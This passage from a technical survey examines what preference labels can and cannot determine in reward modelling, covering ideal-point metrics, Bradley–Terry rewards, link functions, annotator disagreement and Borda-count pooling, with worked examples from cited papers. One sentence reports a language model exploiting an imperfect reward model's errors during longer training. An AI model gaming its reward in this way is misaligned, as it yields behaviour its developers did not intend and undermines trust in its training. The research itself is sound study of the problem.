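$$(x_i - x_j)^\top v' = \delta_{ij} - x_i^\top M' x_i + x_j^\top M' x_j$$

for each pair they compared. Everything on the right is a known number, so these are at most $d$ equations in $d$ unknowns. Because the differences on the left are independent, a solution always exists. (If the comparisons form a cycle, the last one follows from the others and adds no new condition.) The person's $v'$ appears in nobody else's equations, so we can repeat the process for each person without creating a conflict. **Each new person who answers $d$ questions adds $d$ facts and $d$ unknowns, so the metric never gets any closer to being determined.**

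With ten features, a million people who each answer ten questions provide 10 million measurements. There are 10,000,055 unknowns, so we are short by 55, the number of distinct entries in the metric. Yet 605 measurements are enough if 55 people answer 11 questions each. In the example with response lengths, we learn nothing about $m$ from one answer per person, because for any value of $m$ we can choose ideals that fit everyone's answers.

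Yes-or-no labels can't do better than exact measurements of $\delta_{ij}$, since the label probabilities depend only on $\delta_{ij}$. Asking people the same $d$ questions repeatedly doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimates of these differences more precise, and even their exact values are compatible with every metric.

The theorem allows ideals to be anywhere, so an assumption about where they lie can supply the missing information. Suppose we assume that people's ideal lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words. For lengths 1 and 2, $\delta = -3m + 2mu$, so exact answers would have a standard deviation of $2m$ across the population, and we could calculate $m$ from one answer per person. But if the true standard deviation were 200 words, we would estimate $m$ at twice its real value, and we could not detect the mistake from the answers to that question. Canal and colleagues'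 low-rank result also depends on an assumption. It needs fewer than $d$ labels per person because it restricts the metric and the ideals in advance, but metrics that break the restriction may fit the same labels equally well.

With 4,096 features and no such restrictions, each person would have to make more than 4,096 different comparisons on average. Language-model reward models that use ideal points, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, reduce the number of dimensions but also have to learn the features.

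### Items that lie on lines

Wang and colleagues also found an exception to their theorem. If many of the items lie in subspaces with only a few dimensions, such as lines or planes, people can help determine the metric with far fewer answers.

A person's ideal may be somewhere in a ten-dimensional space while the items they compare all lie on one line. We can drop a perpendicular from the ideal to the line, with right angles measured by $M$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the ideal to any item on the line equals the squared length of the perpendicular plus the squared distance from its foot to the item. The perpendicular is the same for every item, so its squared length cancels from every comparison. The person behaves as if their ideal were at the foot, which Wang and colleagues call a phantom ideal point. This leaves one unknown for this person instead of ten, and two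 answers about three items on the line determine both the phantom ideal and the metric along the line, as they did for response lengths.

In an $r$-dimensional subspace, $r + 1$ answers per person are enough, given at least $r(r+1)/2$ people and sufficiently varied items. We then combine the subspace metrics to get the full metric. With two features, for example, a line along each axis gives $M_{11}$ and $M_{22}$, and a diagonal line gives $M_{11} + 2M_{12} + M_{22}$, from which we get $M_{12}$. With ten features, we need at least 55 lines. If one person per line gives two exact answers, that makes 110 measurements, compared with 605 for items in general position. We need fewer measurements because we learn only where each person's phantom ideal lies on one line, not where their real ideal is.

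Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated noisy labels for items on 80 random lines in ten dimensions. It recovered the metric well even when each person answered only two questions. But in theory, estimates from so few noisy answers can be biased, and the paper guarantees that this bias disappears only as the number of answers per person increases.

Real items would rarely lie exactly on a line. In another simulation, Wang and colleagues moved the items slightly off the lines, then fitted a line to each group and projected the items onto it. The method still worked when the displacements were small, but got worse as they grew. Even a slight displacement puts the items in general position, so every metric fits again. But when the items are nearly on a line, a wrong metric can usually fit only if people's ideals are extremely far away, and projecting the items rules out these fits.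 Wang and colleagues leave tests on real item representations and human preferences to future work, so it is not yet known whether responses to prompts have enough of this structure.

### Features of unit length

Some sets of items leave part of the metric undetermined however many questions each person answers. An important case arises when developers scale every feature vector to length 1, as they often do so that only its direction matters. Let $I$ be the identity matrix and add $cI$ to the metric. If $\|x_i\| = 1$, then

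$$x_i^\top (M + cI)\,x_i = x_i^\top M x_i + c\,\|x_i\|^2 = x_i^\top M x_i + c.$$

Every item gains the same constant $c$, which cancels from $\delta_{ij}$. If each person's $v$ stays the same, no one's answer changes for any pair of items. **Preferences between unit-length items therefore determine $M$ only up to adding a multiple of the identity.** The constant $c$ can be any number that keeps $M + cI$ positive definite.

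This is consistent with Canal and colleagues' result, which holds for almost any placement of the items, because that result assumes that the items are spread through the whole space, and the surface of a sphere has no volume. They give an extreme example in which each item has a 1 for one feature and 0 for all the others. If the metric is a multiple of the identity and everyone's ideal has equal amounts of every feature, everyone is indifferent between all the items, and neither the metric's scale nor the ideals can be recovered from the answers. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many metrics fit any set of answers if the items aren't varied enough to make every possible change in $M$ and $v$ detectable. Unit-length items aren't varied enough because they leave a change in $c$ undetectable.

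The ambiguity is harmless for predicting choices between other unit-length items, but it affects almost everything we might want to read from the metric. Take two features with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad M + 4I = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first feature has four times the weight of the second under $M$, but only 1.6 times under $M + 4I$. A person with $v = (-8, -2)$ has an ideal at $(1, 1)$ under $M$ and at $(0.5, 0.2)$ under $M + 4I$. Under both metrics, the squared distance from the corresponding ideal is 3 less for the item $(1, 0)$ than for the item $(0, 1)$.

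A fitting method will still produce a single metric. If it penalises large entries in $M$, for example, it will tend to return a low value of $c$, which exaggerates the differences between the features' weights. Collecting more preferences between unit-length items won't correct this, because those data don't determine $c$.

The two metrics also give different similarity rankings. Take the unit-length items $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $c' = (0.6, -0.8)$. Under $M$, the squared distance from $a$ is 5.76 to $b$ and 2.56 to $c'$, so $a$ is more like $c'$. Under $M + 4I$, the squared distances are 11.52 and 12.8, so $a$ is more like $b$. A single error-free triplet judgement of whether $a$ is more like $b$ or $c'$ would therefore rule out one of the metrics, but preferences between unit-length items cannot, however many are collected.

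## What a single-score reward model can and cannot recover

Standard reward models give each response one score, with no ideal points and no parameters for individual people. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the labels determine the scores well enough for most purposes. The labels determine much less about the features the reward model uses to compute those scores.

### One free constant per prompt

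Only reward differences are identifiable, and labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt. We can therefore add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing how well the model fits those comparisons. If two poems have rewards of 2 and 1, and two answers to a coding question have rewards of 5 and 3, people agree more about which coding answer is better than about which poem is, but we can't conclude from these rewards that the coding answers are better than the poems.

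The constants cause trouble when developers combine several reward models into an ensemble, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains. A cautious ensemble gives each response the lowest score from any of its members. Suppose one reward model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 3. The lowest scores are 0 and 1, so the second response wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores doesn't affect how well it fits the labels, but the lowest scores become 2 and 1, so the first response wins. The paper sets the constants by convention, adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each labelled pair, which pulls each pair's average towards zero.

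Comparing responses to different prompts would link the constants. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, found no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. In their experiments, reward models trained on these comparisons did better, especially when the responses to a single prompt were very similar. But the labels came from another reward model, which scores responses to all prompts on one scale. People may find it much harder to judge whether a poem answers its prompt better than a piece of code answers a different one.

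Even within one prompt, the comparisons have to connect the responses. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, we can add any constant to one pair's scores without changing the fit, so we can't rank A against C. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition for estimating a separate score for each item, which is that the comparison graph must be strongly connected. This means that a chain links any item to any other, with each item in the chain having beaten the next at least once. If one group of items wins every comparison with another group, the best fit pushes the two groups infinitely far apart.

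Preference data sets for reward models are far from meeting this condition. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots using more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the comparison graph consists of thousands of separate pairs.

The reward model connects these pairs through their features $\phi$. If it has a linear head with weights $w$, the difference between two rewards is $w^\top(\phi_1 - \phi_2)$, and fitting the model is a logistic regression on feature differences. Liu and colleagues point out that the labels identify only those directions of $w$ that affect the differences. If the two responses in every labelled pair have the same length, the labels don't determine the weight on length or the reward gap between a short response and a long one.

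### How much depends on the link function

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic link function. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, considers what the labels determine if the link is unknown. Suppose people prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time, B to C 70 per cent of the time, and A to C 80 per cent of the time. Whatever the link, the first two reward gaps must be equal, because they produce the same percentage. The gap between A and C is their sum, so it must be twice as large. (A logistic link would have predicted 84 per cent for A over C.)

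This reasoning requires at least three responses to a prompt. Suppose a function $m$ stretches the reward gaps without changing their order. The stretched gaps must still add up, so

$$m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v),$$

and the only order-preserving functions with this property multiply every gap by the same number. Kallus proves that, if the comparisons are varied enough, they determine the rewards up to one constant per prompt and a single positive factor for all prompts. Not knowing the link therefore costs only the overall scale.

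The proof assumes that the same link applies to every pair, and much less can be recovered if it doesn't. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), each response has its own amount of noise as well as its own mean reward. Doubling all the means and all the noise levels changes no preference probability, so comparisons can't determine the scale of either. The paper's solution is to collect data on how often a response exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. For example, if the noise is normally distributed, a response that exceeds a threshold of 0 in 84 per cent of judgements and a threshold of 1 in 50 per cent must have a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

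*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that people may pay more attention to some pairs than to others, and may have a default that favours one response regardless of its reward. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 73 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 1. The longer answer's reward could be higher by 1, or it could be lower by 1 if people who are skimming have a default of 2 in favour of long answers. The paper proves that if defaults can differ freely between pairs, any rewards are compatible with the labels. More labels of the same kind, or a larger reward model, can't resolve this ambiguity.

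As with triplets, error-free labels reveal only the order. The logistic fit then has no finite optimum, because widening every gap always makes the labels more probable, so the final gap sizes depend on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, for sequences of actions, comparisons with logistic noise contain more information about rewards than error-free ones. It also shows that error-free choices between lotteries determine the total reward of each sequence up to a scale factor and a constant. For example, someone who is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C must value B exactly halfway between the other two.

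### The feature space stays free

Now suppose that we know every reward exactly. We still can't recover the feature space. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace the features $\phi$ by $A\phi$, and replace the weights $w$ by $A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. Then

$$(A^{-\top}w)^\top (A\phi) = w^\top A^{-1}A\,\phi = w^\top\phi.$$

Every reward is unchanged, and so is the probability of every label. **The distances between responses can change almost arbitrarily, so preference labels don't determine which responses are similar.**

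For example, take three responses with two features, detail and warmth, and let $w = (1, 1)$. Let $A$ double detail and halve warmth. The new weights are then $(0.5, 2)$.

| Response | Original features | New features | Reward in both spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| b | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 2 |
| c | (0, 3) | (0, 1.5) | 3 |

In the original space, b is 2 away from a and c is 3 away, so the nearest neighbour of a is b. In the new space, b is 4 away and c is 1.5 away, so the nearest neighbour is c. A single triplet anchored at a would distinguish the two spaces, but preference labels cannot, however many are collected.

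If developers freeze the features and train only the head, the labels can determine $w$ but cannot affect the distances, which come from the language model's earlier training on text. If they train the features too, the labels affect the distances, but many other sets of distances would fit the labels equally well. Which set training produces depends on its starting point and on any penalties that favour some features over others. If the head is a neural network, even more sets of distances fit, because the network can also undo nonlinear distortions of the features.

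This ambiguity is larger than the one for unit-length items, where the features were known and the metric was known except for a multiple of the identity. A linear head uses only one direction in the feature space. Two responses with equal rewards may share a position or be far apart in a direction perpendicular to $w$, and their labels would be the same in either case.

### An ideal point at infinity

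A linear head also has a place in the ideal point model. Give a response the reward $-\tfrac1t\|\phi - u\|^2$, put the ideal point at $u = \tfrac{t}{2}w$, and multiply out the square:

$$-\frac1t\left\|\phi - \frac t2 w\right\|^2 = w^\top\phi - \frac{\|\phi\|^2}{t} - \frac{t\,\|w\|^2}{4}.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in every comparison. As $t$ grows, the ideal moves further away in the direction of $w$, the middle term shrinks to zero, and the reward differences approach those of the linear head, $w^\top(\phi_1 - \phi_2)$. Without the factor $1/t$, the differences between squared distances would grow without limit.

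Responses with equal rewards lie on a circle around the ideal, and if the ideal is very distant, the part of the circle that passes through the responses is almost straight. With a linear head, they lie on an exactly straight line, and moving in the direction of $w$ always increases the reward. Psychologists call this the vector model. It suits accuracy, but it suits length only if the features already measure how far a response is from the right length.

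How distant the ideal must be depends on the responses. Let $w = (1, 0)$ and compare responses at $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 0)$. The linear head prefers the first by 1. With the ideal at $(5, 0)$, the person prefers the second by 0.2. With the ideal at $(50, 0)$, they prefer the first by 0.88, and at $(500, 0)$ by 0.988. At any finite distance, some pairs with nearly equal linear scores can still come out in the wrong order. *VIPSCAL* (2005) describes a method for fitting vectors and ideal points together. It attributes the method's degenerate solutions, which fit the data without giving an informative map, to the mistaken belief that a vector and a distant ideal are interchangeable.

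If every feature vector has length 1, the ideal can be at a finite point instead of at infinity. The term $\|\phi\|^2$ is then constant and cancels, so a linear head with weights $w$ gives exactly the same preferences as an ideal point at $w/2$. We can't tell from the labels whether people want as much as possible in one direction or have a finite ideal.

### What fitting recovers when the model is wrong

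Real preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, but training will still produce a score for every response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what these scores mean. For each pair, let $\omega$ be the true probability that people prefer the first response. Apart from constants that don't affect the fit, the training loss equals

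$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega \,\|\, \sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)\Big],$$

where the average gives each pair a weight in proportion to how often labellers compare it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted probability is from the true one, and is zero only if they are equal. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the closest set of probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model can represent, which Pukdee and colleagues call a projection.

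The weights matter whenever the fit is imperfect, and they can determine the ranking. Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each two-thirds of the time, as can happen when the labels come from people with different tastes. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every response the same reward. If nearly all the labels compare 1 with 2, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the fitted rewards approach 0.35 for response 1, 0 for response 3 and −0.35 for response 2. The model then matches the majority preference between 1 and 2 but reverses it for the other two pairs.

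Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the model is right. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, the Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences exactly, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of getting $y$ from the preferred and the rejected source. A response that is three times as common among the preferred ones has a reward of about 1.1. Developers who create the preferred response by editing the rejected one break this condition, and the paper advises them to suspect that the model may not fit.

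In a simulation, they altered a set of preferences so that no Bradley–Terry model could represent them but the projection stayed the same. With 131,072 labels, the fitted rewards were close to the projection for both the original and the altered preferences. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More labels would reduce the error for the original preferences towards zero, but part of the error for the altered ones would remain.

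With limited data, accuracy depends on the margin and connectivity of the comparisons. The margin is the difference between two responses' true rewards. When it is larger, the model can rank the pair correctly despite larger estimation errors. Connectivity measures how well the labelled pairs cover the differences that matter in the test data. For separate scores without features, it depends on how well linked the comparison graph is, and is zero if the graph is disconnected. For a linear head, connectivity is low when test responses differ in a direction that hardly varies within the labelled pairs, such as length when both responses in each labelled pair are equally long.

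Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets, using frozen features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all the heads on responses from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks, and used a stronger reward model to label the responses.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
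| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused data sets despite its smaller margins, which fits the idea that its comparisons cover the test responses better. But connectivity and accuracy are only loosely related. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly lower accuracy, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because its training data came from the same source as the test. In simulations, too, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

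### Richer features and conflicting preferences

A natural response to a poor fit is to give the reward model more features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that this removes only part of the error. Let $\bar p$ be the share of people who prefer one response to another, averaged over everyone. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that have the same features. The excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a perfect predictor of $\bar p$, splits exactly into two terms:

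$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that remain visible through the features but that no single score can reproduce.

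Their example uses the same three responses, each preferred to the next two-thirds of the time. Response 1 has features $(1,0)$, response 2 has $(0,1)$ and response 3 has $(1,1)$. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish responses 1 and 3. Response 2 loses to response 1 as often as it beats response 3, so the average preference between response 2 and the pair is 50 per cent. Equal rewards fit that average perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, so the embedding loss falls to zero. But the conflicting preferences no longer average out, and equal rewards are still the best fit, so the agreement cost rises to 0.057 and the total error is unchanged.

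More generally, coarse features average over conflicts, which reappear when the features become richer. Dong and colleagues prove that as features are added, the lower bound on the embedding loss falls and the lower bound on the agreement cost rises. These are only bounds, so the agreement cost itself doesn't have to rise at every step. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and simulated preferences, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose with more dimensions.

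The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one. The split alone doesn't imply this, because a flexible head can ignore the new features and reproduce its old scores. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, adding features therefore can't increase the lowest possible total. Any increase must come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the head. The firmer conclusion is that enlarging the feature space of a single-score model can't remove the agreement cost.

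### When the order of rewards is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that developers often need neither accurate reward differences nor the Bradley–Terry model. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a developer generates N responses to a prompt, say 500, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards leaves that choice unchanged. Sun and colleagues therefore propose order consistency as the goal, meaning that the reward model should rank responses in the same order as the true reward.

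One way to pursue this goal is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without seeing the response it was paired with, and to use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. Sun and colleagues compared this method with Bradley–Terry training in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and two data sets. The classifiers generally selected better responses from sets of 500 and were more robust to noisy labels, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

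Their theoretical guarantee applies only if the reward model's ranking agrees with more than 85 per cent of the labels, so it is narrower than these results suggest. With 30 per cent flip noise, even the true ranking falls below that threshold. The experiments also used only best-of-N sampling, partly because running reinforcement learning in so many settings would have taken too much computation.

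Reinforcement learning does depend on the sizes of the rewards. With the usual KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A constant for each prompt cancels from this formula. An unknown overall scale does little harm either, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and developers can adjust $\beta$ until the model is as close to the reference as they want.

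Other changes to the rewards affect the trained model even if they preserve the order. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability and $\beta = 1$. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the trained model produces them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the figures are 49, 44 and 7 per cent. Best-of-N sampling would make the same choices in both cases.

Reward sizes matter even more when the outcome of an action depends on chance, which is why Skalse and colleagues find that order alone is insufficient in that case. An AI agent might have to choose between an action that always leads to the middle outcome and one that leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. If the rewards are 2, 1.9 and 0, the safe action is better because it earns 1.9, while the gamble earns 1 on average. If the middle reward is 0.1 instead, the order is the same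 but the gamble is better.

The sizes of the rewards also affect how fast a model learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the language model is likely to produce, because there is little to push it towards one response over another. They measure the spread of these scores by their variance. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum.

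To test this, they took a reward model as the ground truth and made a copy that ranked every pair in the same order but with smaller gaps between likely responses. On a common scale, the copy had a variance of 0.11. A reward model trained on the language model's own responses had a variance of 0.63, although it ranked only 66 per cent of such responses correctly. Training on the perfectly accurate copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models even beat training on the ground truth. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the language model began to exploit their errors.

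## Telling random error from lasting disagreement

When people split 50–50 between two responses, a single-score reward model gives the responses equal rewards. That is reasonable if everyone is unsure which is better. But the split could also come from two camps that are each certain of the opposite answer. Either response will then displease half the users, and separate rewards for each camp would serve them better. Or people may have no preference and have chosen at random because the form didn't let them skip the question, in which case asking more people would waste money.

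### What anonymous labels determine

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a set of anonymous labels can reveal about the cause of a split. Imagine that each person answers the same question many times. Count +1 when they prefer the first response, −1 when they prefer the second and 0 when they have no preference. Let $m$ be a person's average answer and $a$ the fraction of their answers that are 0. Three numbers then describe the population:

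- $\mu$, the average of $m$, is the overall direction of preference.
- $\tau$, the variance of $m$ between people, is the persistent disagreement.
- $\alpha$, the average of $a$, is the share of answers with no preference behind them.

A form that forces a choice turns every 0 into +1 or −1. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people do this by tossing a fair coin, which gives the labels their best chance of being informative. The share of people who choose the first response is then $(1+\mu)/2$. If each label comes from a new, anonymous person, the labels depend on nothing else, so they determine $\mu$ but leave $\tau$ and $\alpha$ free to take any values in the region

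$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

The limits exist because someone who has no preference a fraction $a$ of the time can't have an average answer larger than $1-a$ in absolute value. Therefore $m^2 \le 1-a$, and averaging over people gives $\mu^2 + \tau \le 1 - \alpha$. Every point in the region is possible because a population in which everyone is alike has $\tau = 0$, one in which each person is either certain or completely indifferent has the largest possible $\tau$, and mixing the two gives every value in between.

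If 60 per cent of people choose the shorter of two responses, $\mu$ is 0.2. The persistent disagreement could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.96, and the share of answers without a preference anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Only a unanimous vote would leave a single explanation. With a 60 per cent majority, more anonymous labels measure the percentage more precisely but don't narrow the range of explanations.

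For the 50–50 split, the explanations differ in what would happen if we asked people again or let them decline to choose:

| Explanation | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | People who change their answer when asked again | People who choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two certain camps | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

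### Asking the same person twice

Two answers of +1 or −1 have a product of 1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the probability of disagreement is half of one minus the average product. For two different people, the average product is $\mu^2$. For one person who answers twice, it is the average of $m^2$, which equals $\mu^2 + \tau$. Subtracting one probability from the other gives

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

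With a 60–40 split, two people disagree 48 per cent of the time. If individuals also contradict themselves 48 per cent of the time, $\tau$ is zero and people don't differ in any lasting way. If they never contradict themselves, $\tau$ is 0.96 and people fall into two groups with fixed answers.

Measuring $\tau$ for a single question takes many respondents. By the error bound that Saravanan and colleagues derive, about 3,500 people who answer twice and 14,000 who answer once are needed to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. But the equation also holds for averages over many questions, so a developer who only needs the average level of persistent disagreement in a data set can collect two people's answers and one repeat for each question.

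A "no preference" option distinguishes people who are unsure from people who have no preference, and it measures $\alpha$ directly. Repeats can't distinguish them, since both groups contradict themselves half the time. Together, the repeats and the extra option determine all three numbers. Reward models can also learn from the "no preference" answers. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to data with ties.

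The calculation assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, apart from their stable preferences. People who remember what they chose last time will seem more consistent than they are, which inflates $\tau$. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes inserting duplicate questions into annotators' work and tying payment to how often their answers match, which would give them a reason to remember. The coin-toss assumption also fails if people with no preference always pick the longer response, in which case their answers will look like a lasting preference for length.

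Even a correct estimate of $\tau$ doesn't show why people differ. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two annotators judging which response is more helpful, where one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may repeat the same answers next month, so their disagreement counts towards $\tau$, even though clearer instructions might remove it. A personalised reward model would learn each annotator's reading of the word as if it were a preference.

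### What an agreement rate implies

If we know only how often two people agree, the consequences range from mild to serious. Suppose the rate is 73 per cent. If each question has a correct answer and all the disagreement is flip noise with the same rate $p$, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = (1-p)^2 + p^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad (1-2p)^2 = 2a - 1.$$

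For $a = 0.73$, $p$ is about 0.16. Developers can overcome this noise by collecting $1/(1-2p)^2$, or about 2.2, times as much data.

The disagreement could instead be entirely persistent. Two people also agree 73 per cent of the time if 84 per cent of the population always chooses one response and 16 per cent always chooses the other. More labels will measure this split more precisely, but any single score will rank the responses wrongly for one of the groups. Test accuracy can't distinguish this split from random error, because the best single-score model predicts 84 per cent of the labels in both cases. People would also agree at the same rate if they were unanimous on 46 per cent of the questions and evenly split on the rest.

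Self-consistency rates help to separate random error from lasting disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two chatbot responses to their own past questions, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. They repeated their choice 73.9 per cent of the time when they had originally called the response much better, and 58.6 per cent of the time when they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, the overall rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

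If these inconsistencies were flips at a constant rate, a self-consistency of 68 per cent would imply an error rate of 20 per cent. Two different people would agree at most 68 per cent of the time on average, because $\tau$ can't be negative. But everyone in the study judged responses to their own questions, so we can't measure agreement between people, which we would need to calculate $\tau$.

The study also suggests how often people have no preference. Participants chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgements, or 18 per cent, even though the researchers used a language model to select pairs that differed substantially. A form without that option would have recorded a preference in all 148.

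A reward model can predict people's choices more often than people repeat them. When people answer twice, either answer can contain an error, whereas a perfect prediction is compared with only one answer. In the paper, people repeated their clear preferences 73.9 per cent of the time, and the reward model predicted 72.8 per cent of them. If random error is equally likely to flip any answer, a perfect model would predict about 85 per cent of their answers.

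For judgements of similarity, the evidence points to lasting differences between people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.606 for similarity of form, but only 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Yet individuals gave stable ratings when they later saw the same pair with the responses in reverse order. Pooling triplets about meaning from many people may therefore average over several different embeddings.

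Unstable answers don't necessarily cancel out either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators in two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, tended to err in particular directions. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any annotators would change some narrow majorities, but independent errors are unlikely to shift the averages in a consistent direction.

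Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers don't reflect a preference. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that, on several political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave nearly random answers. But they see value in some inconsistent answers. Someone who chooses one response in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, which can be reasonable to train on. However, the same 75 per cent might instead reflect the order in which the responses appeared on the screen.

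### What pooled labels optimise

When developers pool everyone's labels, the reward model has to combine conflicting preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They show that the reward model combines the preferences in the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. If every response has its own score and labellers compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the responses by their Borda counts.

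The fitted reward can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the vote, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so its Borda count is 0.7. The fitted reward for B is about 0.3 higher than the reward for A, although most people prefer A. Without the comparisons involving C, A would have the higher reward.

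Another way to calculate the Borda count is to average a response's percentile in each person's ranking. The count therefore doesn't reflect how much anyone gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college in the United States, but most of its users are from high-income families and prefer other content. Suppose the information is worth 10 points of utility to the 20 per cent of users who need it, and lowers the utility of the rest by 1 point because it annoys them. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but 80 per cent of the labels oppose it, so the reward model will learn to score responses higher without it.

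*The Sign Estimator* similarly criticises standard pooling for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think giving strong preferences more weight is always better, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

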